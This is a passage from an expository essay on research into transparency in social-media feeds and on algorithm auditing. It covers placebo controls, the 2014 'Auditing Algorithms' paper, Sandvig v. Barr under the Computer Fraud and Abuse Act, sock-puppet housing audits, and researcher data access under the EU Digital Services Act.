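Chalmers and MacColl also wanted designers to show uncertainty, but the uncertainty they described came from the equipment. Nobody knew exactly where the museum visitor was standing, so it was honest to draw the position as a blurred area. Facebook, by contrast, has the scores that led its software to drop a post, even if nobody can put them into a simple sentence. The company is therefore choosing to leave users with some of their uncertainty. Seamful design can help people cope with that uncertainty, but it could also give a platform an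 excuse to offer vague hints when it could give a precise answer.

Better answers also have limits. Eslamimehdiabadi gave people different amounts of information about how an algorithm filtered reviews. More information helped them understand a decision, but it did not change whether they agreed with it. This is discouraging for companies that hope transparency will win over their critics, but it matters less for Karahalios's argument, because people have to understand a decision to disagree with it on its merits.

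### Controls that do nothing

*The Illusion of Control* (2018), by Vaccaro, Karahalios and colleagues, gives a reason to be wary of controls. Participants used an experimental feed with settings that either worked or behaved randomly. They were more satisfied with the feed when it had controls, whether or not the controls worked. When the results did not match their expectations, they often blamed themselves, much as the FeedVis participants had for missing posts that Facebook had hidden.

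The placebo result weakens some of the evidence from 2015. Many FeedVis participants reported afterwards that they had begun to manage their feeds, and the paper listed a stronger feeling of control as a benefit, but that feeling is poor evidence of actual control. The result also strengthens the case for combining controls with seams, because a user who can see what a setting did might notice that it did nothing.

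Real settings are also hard to find. Karahalios told the press in 2015 that Facebook's controls were hidden, and Hsu, Karahalios and colleagues tested this in *Awareness, Navigation, and Use of Feed Control Settings Online* (2020). Everyone they interviewed struggled to find at least one setting. Yet nearly all changed a setting once they came across it, so lack of interest does not explain why people leave settings alone.

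More recent prototypes try to avoid menus altogether. *Bonsai* (2025) let users of the social network Bluesky describe the feed they wanted in ordinary language. They filtered out posts they disliked and discovered new ones, but this took more effort than they were used to, and they wanted to see how the system worked before trusting it. *PILOT* (2025) also deals with controls for authoring a feed, while Barua, Wang and Zhang's *Compass* (2026) aims to keep a feed in line with what its user wants by drawing on reflections made during use. *PILOT* and *Compass* both cite the 2016 folk theories paper. Someone who can write "show me everything my cousin posts" no longer needs a theory about likes and comments, but she still needs a way to check whether the software did as she asked.

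## Why outsiders should be able to audit platforms

A seam can show a woman that the software left out four of her cousin's posts, but not whether it treats people like her worse than others, because she sees only her own feed. Sandvig, Hamilton, Karahalios and Langbort (2014) took up this problem in *Auditing Algorithms*, a paper for a conference in Seattle that May, about a month before the outcry over the emotional contagion study.

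They began by observing that an algorithm can serve several goals at once. A search engine that annoyed its users would not last long, but one that pleases them can still favour its owner. In 2010 the researcher Benjamin Edelman found that Google Health always came first in his Google searches for health terms, although the company had publicly said it would never hard-code such a preference. Someone looking up a worrying symptom might be as happy with Google's page as with the Mayo Clinic's. This hurt Google's competitors, but users had little reason to notice.

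Harm can also spread without anyone intending it. In 2012 a group of women on YouTube made videos with thumbnails showing their cleavage and labelled them as "responses" to popular videos, often about news or politics. This made YouTube's software more likely to recommend their videos to people who had just watched the popular ones, and the women earned money from the advertising. Sandvig and his co-authors worried that YouTube might end up recommending sexualized videos to people interested in politics, though they admitted that nobody had studied whether it did. A single such recommendation could have many causes, and it becomes a public problem only if it happens to a great many viewers.

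Discrimination shows most clearly why an audit needs more than one person's experience. In 2012 Latanya Sweeney, a Harvard professor, searched for her own name on Google and saw an advertisement headed "Latanya Sweeney. Arrested?" She had no arrest record. A colleague's name brought up a neutral advertisement from the same company. *Auditing Algorithms* (Metaxa, Park and colleagues, 2021) describes how she then collected the advertisements for more than 2,000 real names. They were up to 25% more likely to suggest an arrest record for names more common among Black people. Her first search had made her suspicious, but she needed the larger sample to show a pattern. Even then she could not tell whether the advertiser had targeted those names or Google's software had learned which wording drew more clicks.

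### Crandall's complaint

The 2014 paper's main historical example is SABRE, an airline booking system that American Airlines launched with IBM in 1960. By the mid-1970s, travel agents across the United States were using its terminals to book flights on most airlines. American's employees noticed that agents tended to pick the first flight on the list, even when a better one appeared below it. The employees began choosing sorting criteria that favored American's own flights, and called the work "screen science".

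Travel agents and rival airlines noticed that the top result was often an American Airlines flight that took much longer and cost more than the alternatives, and the government opened antitrust investigations. Robert Crandall, the airline's president, did not deny the bias and told Congress that favouring his own flights was the "competitive raison d'etre" of the system. Sandvig and colleagues use the term "Crandall's complaint" for the question of why a company would pay for an expensive algorithm if it can't bias it in its own favour.

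In 1984 the Civil Aeronautics Board required booking systems to give anyone who asked the criteria they used to order flights and the weight of each one. This transparency rule suited a list of flights whose prices and durations anyone could compare, but users of a personalized feed have no such list in common.

### Testers, fake résumés and the ethics of lying

The four authors chose the audit study as their method. Economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed it in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination by landlords. In its usual form, two people who differ in race but otherwise seem alike apply for the same home, and the researchers compare the answers. A single refusal doesn't prove discrimination, because the landlord may have had another reason, but a difference over hundreds of visits is hard to explain any other way.

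Live testers are never quite identical, and they may behave differently if they expect a landlord to be prejudiced. Researchers can avoid both problems by sending letters instead. For a 2004 study, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements with invented résumés, giving some applicants names common among white Americans and others names common among Black Americans. Applicants with white-sounding names got 50% more calls for interviews. Because the researchers assigned the names themselves, they could attribute the gap to the names.

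Audits break the ordinary rules of research ethics. The people under study do not consent, the researchers deceive them and waste their time, and the aim is often to show that they have behaved badly or even illegally. Sandvig and colleagues defended audits by citing the Belmont Report, the main American statement of research ethics, which weighs risks against benefits. They also gave an example of a study whose risks outweighed its benefits. In 2001 a Columbia business professor studied customer service by writing to New York restaurants and falsely claiming that their food had poisoned him. His dean called it "an egregious error in judgment", and two dozen restaurant owners sued.

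The early housing audits estimated how common discrimination was among landlords in general, so no particular landlord mattered much. An algorithm audit of Google or Facebook targets a single company, which can fight back.

### Five ways to audit an algorithm

The paper compares five designs:

| Design | What researchers do | What they can learn | What gets in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code audit | Read the platform's code | The rules as programmers wrote them | Trade secrecy, and harms that appear only when the code meets real data |
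| Noninvasive user audit | Ask users what they saw, or collect it from them | What real people experience | Poor memory, unbalanced samples and no way to isolate a cause |
| Scraping audit | Send a site many automated requests | What the site shows publicly, on a large scale | Terms of service, computer crime law and no way to isolate a cause |
| Sock-puppet audit | Invent users who differ in a chosen trait | Whether that trait changes the results | The same legal risks, plus the false data the researchers put into the system |
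| Collaborative audit | Recruit many people to run tests and pool the results | Much the same as with sock puppets, using human testers | Cost, recruitment and false data if the testers play a part |

Karahalios and her coauthors doubted that reading a platform's code would reveal much. No programmer writes a line telling the software to discriminate by race. Reddit, a discussion site, had published most of its ranking code, and expert programmers still disagreed in public about what part of it did. They tested it by putting data in and looking at what came out, which is what an auditor does anyway. Reddit also kept one piece of the code secret to stop spammers from exploiting it. The law professor Frank Pasquale had proposed showing code only to trusted experts, which would solve the spam problem, but the code would still be hard to interpret.

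Sandvig and colleagues thought collaborative audits were the most promising kind, largely for legal reasons. One of the four researchers had recently received legal advice that scraping was almost certainly a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. A person hired to type the same searches by hand would probably be safe, and the researchers found this difference absurd.

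Volunteers might also audit platforms. People who bid for hotel rooms on Priceline were already pooling their bids and results on a website called BiddingForTravel. They had come to suspect that the "average bid" Priceline displayed as advice was false.

FeedVis, which Karahalios presented at Harvard that July as a first step towards a collaborative audit, does not fit neatly into the table. It collected what 40 real users saw and changed nothing about them, so it was closer to a noninvasive user audit, except that it used software instead of relying on users' memories. According to Matias, the communication scholar Tarleton Gillespie asked at the event whether "audit" was the right word, since classic audits use invented applicants. Sandvig agreed that the metaphor was imperfect.

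### Transparency and auditability

A platform is auditable if outsiders can test its system, whether or not they can see the code. This differs from transparency, which means that the company publishes how the system works. Karahalios and her coauthors end their 2014 paper by calling for "regulation toward auditability". They ask for an exception to the hacking law for audits in the public interest, and for research associations to stop treating a company's terms of service as binding on scholars. They also propose what they call an algorithm observatory, with the money and staff to test platforms routinely.

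At the Harvard event two months later, Langbort said that transparency alone was not enough and that holding companies accountable for their auditability mattered more. He suggested that users might learn more from a "test drive" than from the code.

Auditing also partly avoids the problem with folk theories. At the same event, the anthropologist Nick Seaver asked whether theories that people develop collaboratively might be folk theories too. Karahalios answered that researchers could look for what users' theories had in common. Sandvig suggested giving people collaborative tasks in which they work out what will happen if they do a certain thing. An audit similarly tests what happens. If a site shows different homes to two invented house-hunters who differ only in race, that finding is valid even if nobody can explain the ranking.

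An outside audit does not show what a company intended. Langbort acknowledged this, though he thought suggestive results might persuade a court to order the company to hand over more information. An audit also does not determine what counts as wrong. Financial auditors compare a company's books with agreed standards, and the four authors pointed out that no such standards existed for algorithms. Racial steering in housing is illegal, but there is no agreement on how many of a friend's posts a fair feed should show.

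### The lawsuit

In June 2016 Karahalios, Sandvig, two computer scientists at Northeastern University and the publisher of *The Intercept* sued the US Attorney General. The American Civil Liberties Union represented them in challenging the part of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act that makes it a crime to obtain information by accessing a computer without authorization or exceeding authorized access. On the government's reading, breaking a website's terms of service could be a crime under this provision, punishable by up to a year in prison for a basic first offence.

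The United States District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2018) describes a program Karahalios and Sandvig were writing to create bots, each with several invented profiles. The bots would browse in ways associated with people of a particular race, search for homes on real estate sites and record which properties the sites showed them. Many of those sites banned bots, scraping or both. Karahalios and Sandvig had already begun some of the work.

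Judge John Bates ruled in March 2018 that this plan was not a crime. He reasoned that recording information any visitor can see is only a way of using it, and that a bot is a tool for collecting what a person could gather by hand. He therefore dismissed Karahalios's and Sandvig's claims. The Northeastern researchers, Alan Mislove and Christo Wilson, remained in the case because they intended to open fake accounts on hiring sites, which he thought the law covered. The ACLU (2018) welcomed the ruling even though it removed some of the group's clients from the lawsuit.

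Two years later, in the United States District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2020), Bates held that breaking a consumer website's terms of service is not a crime under the Act, so the fake accounts were lawful too. Punishing such violations, he wrote, "risks turning each website into its own criminal jurisdiction". He dismissed the case as moot because the planned research was legal, and did not decide whether the First Amendment protected it.

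The plaintiffs appealed anyway, because one judge's opinion did not bind prosecutors elsewhere. The docket on PacerMonitor (2020) lists Karahalios among the plaintiffs. In June 2021 the Supreme Court read the Act narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States*, a case about a police officer who had misused a database. According to ACLU of DC's *Sandvig v. Barr*, the justices mentioned the researchers' case as an example, and the plaintiffs then dropped their appeal. The organization calls this a victory, and it was a substantial one, though the Court left open in a footnote whether limits written into contracts or policies could ever count under the Act.

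The rulings also concerned only criminal liability. Bates noted that breaking terms of service could still have consequences under civil law. A platform can therefore threaten to sue a researcher, or close the researcher's account.

### Invented house-hunters

Karahalios's group carried out a housing audit much like the one in the lawsuit. In *Auditing Race and Gender Discrimination in Online Housing Markets*, Asplund, Eslami and colleagues (2020) gave sock puppets browsing histories meant to signal a race, a gender or a combination of the two. Joshua Asplund had developed the work in a master's thesis that Karahalios advised. In 2014 the collaborative design had looked best because the other designs carried legal risk, but when the team began collecting data in December 2018, Bates had already ruled that the Act did not cover bots on public pages.

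The team ran two tests over about three months. In one, they recorded the ads that websites served to each profile and counted those for housing. In the other, they sent the profiles to major real estate sites and compared the order in which the sites recommended properties. For each visit, they saved the location searched and details of the top results, such as price and number of rooms, according to the description of the housing audit's public dataset (Karahalios, 2020, *Data for*).

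Asplund and colleagues looked for what they call indirect discrimination, a correlation between what a site shows and a trait such as race, even if the site never records the trait. Profiles of different races received different numbers and types of housing advertisements, and the property recommendations showed a gender bias. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Systems* (2021) calls their method a test of disparate impact, the legal idea that a practice can be unfair because of its effects, whatever its purpose.

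The sock puppets signaled race only through browsing histories that researchers associate with it, however, so the study shows how the sites and advertisers responded to those histories. If many Black house-hunters browse differently from the puppets, they may see something else. A résumé audit has a similar weakness, because employers may infer social class as well as race from a name. The published data let other researchers check the comparison, but the sites may have changed since March 2019.

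The method has since spread to housing advice from AI. *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment* (2026) adapts paired testing to check whether seven large language models steer people towards different neighbourhoods based on their race. *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (2026), also on AI housing recommendations, cites the 2014 audit paper.

### An author of the contagion study joins the auditors

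Metaxa and colleagues' 2021 monograph turned the proposal into a handbook. Its seven authors, who include Karahalios, Sandvig and Wilson from the lawsuit, had together carried out more than 35 audits of services ranging from search engines to ride-hailing and online dating. Another of the seven, Jeff Hancock, had also co-written Facebook's emotional contagion study.

Metaxa and colleagues distinguish audits from the experiments companies run on their users. In an A/B test, a company shows different versions of a product to different people and studies how they react. An auditor studies the system itself, from outside, and draws conclusions only from aggregate results. When an audit does experiment on people, they write, the participants are usually paid and have consented. In the contagion study, by contrast, Facebook altered its own feeds to study its users without their knowledge. Metaxa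 and colleagues wanted to separate audits from that study, but the contrast is not evidence that Hancock had changed his mind about it.

They also acknowledge that audits place some burden on the audited company, because automated searches use its servers without its agreement. They think auditors have political power because their findings can change the systems they study. Metaxa and colleagues published the monograph in November 2021, before Twitter ended free access to its API and the EU adopted its Digital Services Act, so it doesn't show what Karahalios thinks of either.

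### Friends who never signed

Legal permission to test a platform is of little use if the platform supplies no data. FeedVis depended on Facebook's API for posts by a participant's friends. In April 2014 Facebook announced that it would end most access to friends' data, and existing applications lost it a year later. At the Harvard event in July 2014, Judith Donath, a scholar of online social life, argued that someone could reconstruct the full list of posts even without the API. That would have meant visiting friends' pages one by one, and automating this would have broken Facebook's terms.

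There was a good reason to close this channel. Each FeedVis participant signed a consent form, but that gave researchers access to private posts from hundreds of friends who had not signed one. A woman who shared news of an illness with 200 friends had not agreed to let one of them pass it to a university, and she could not refuse or withdraw because nobody told her.

The Cambridge Analytica scandal showed what that kind of access made possible. Aleksandr Kogan, a psychology researcher at the University of Cambridge, built a personality quiz that about 270,000 people installed. It collected data on them and their friends, which he passed to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. The story broke in March 2018, and in April Facebook estimated that up to 87 million people might be affected. Kogan was an academic and the people who took his quiz had clicked to agree, so Facebook's software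 could not have distinguished his request for friends' data from one by a researcher with better intentions.

FeedVis showed participants only what they could already see on their friends' pages, and just a few dozen people used it. Karahalios said at Harvard that the team had tried to be as careful about consent as possible and might use online consent forms as the project grew. Langbort said the team still had to work out its own privacy and data-sharing problems. These are reasons to trust the team, but they do not replace the friends' consent, and a larger FeedVis would have made that problem worse.

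Researchers could have reduced the privacy problem by collecting less data. A tool can show a participant that one of a friend's five posts reached the feed by counting the posts, without sending their text to a university. Sock puppets avoid the problem almost entirely because they expose no real person's history, but they could not have replaced FeedVis because they have no real friends or relatives.

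Another answer is data donation, in which volunteers install software that copies what a platform shows them. New York University researchers used a browser extension to study political advertising on Facebook this way. In August 2021 Facebook disabled their accounts, saying that the extension collected information about people who had not agreed to it. The researchers replied that those people were advertisers. Facebook also cited its privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, but the agency said the settlement did not prevent exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. The privacy objection is serious when the information is about a friend's illness, but much weaker when it is the name of a political advertiser.

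### Access by permission

Public data also became harder to get, although the case for protecting it is weaker. Twitter announced the end of free API access in February 2023. In August 2024 Meta shut down CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and researchers had used to track how public posts spread on Facebook and Instagram. Researchers have to apply to use Meta's replacement, the Meta Content Library.

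The European Union has tried to make data access a legal duty. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to let qualifying researchers use data that is already public. Vetted researchers can also request internal data through a national regulator if they are independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and can keep the data secure. The research must concern "systemic risks" in the EU, such as threats to fundamental rights or elections. The detailed rules for internal data took effect in October 2025.

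That month the European Commission said in preliminary findings that Meta and TikTok had made it too burdensome for researchers to request public data, often leaving them with partial or unreliable results. In December 2025 it fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million, in part for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

Having a regulator vet requests for data addresses much of the privacy objection, because someone other than the researcher decides whether the question justifies access. But the regulator's approval does not make the data complete, and a company that supplies the data for its own audit can shape the result. Researchers still need sock puppet accounts or donated data to check the company's data against what users see.

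The Act also requires the largest platforms to pay for yearly independent audits. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* warns that traditional audit firms, with their standard procedures and tight timelines, may dilute the more ambitious methods researchers have developed. A firm that works for the company it examines is also very different from the outsiders Karahalios and her co-authors had in mind in 2014. Their collaborative audits were open to amateurs such as the hotel bidders on BiddingForTravel, who had no university affiliation and would not pass the EU's vetting.
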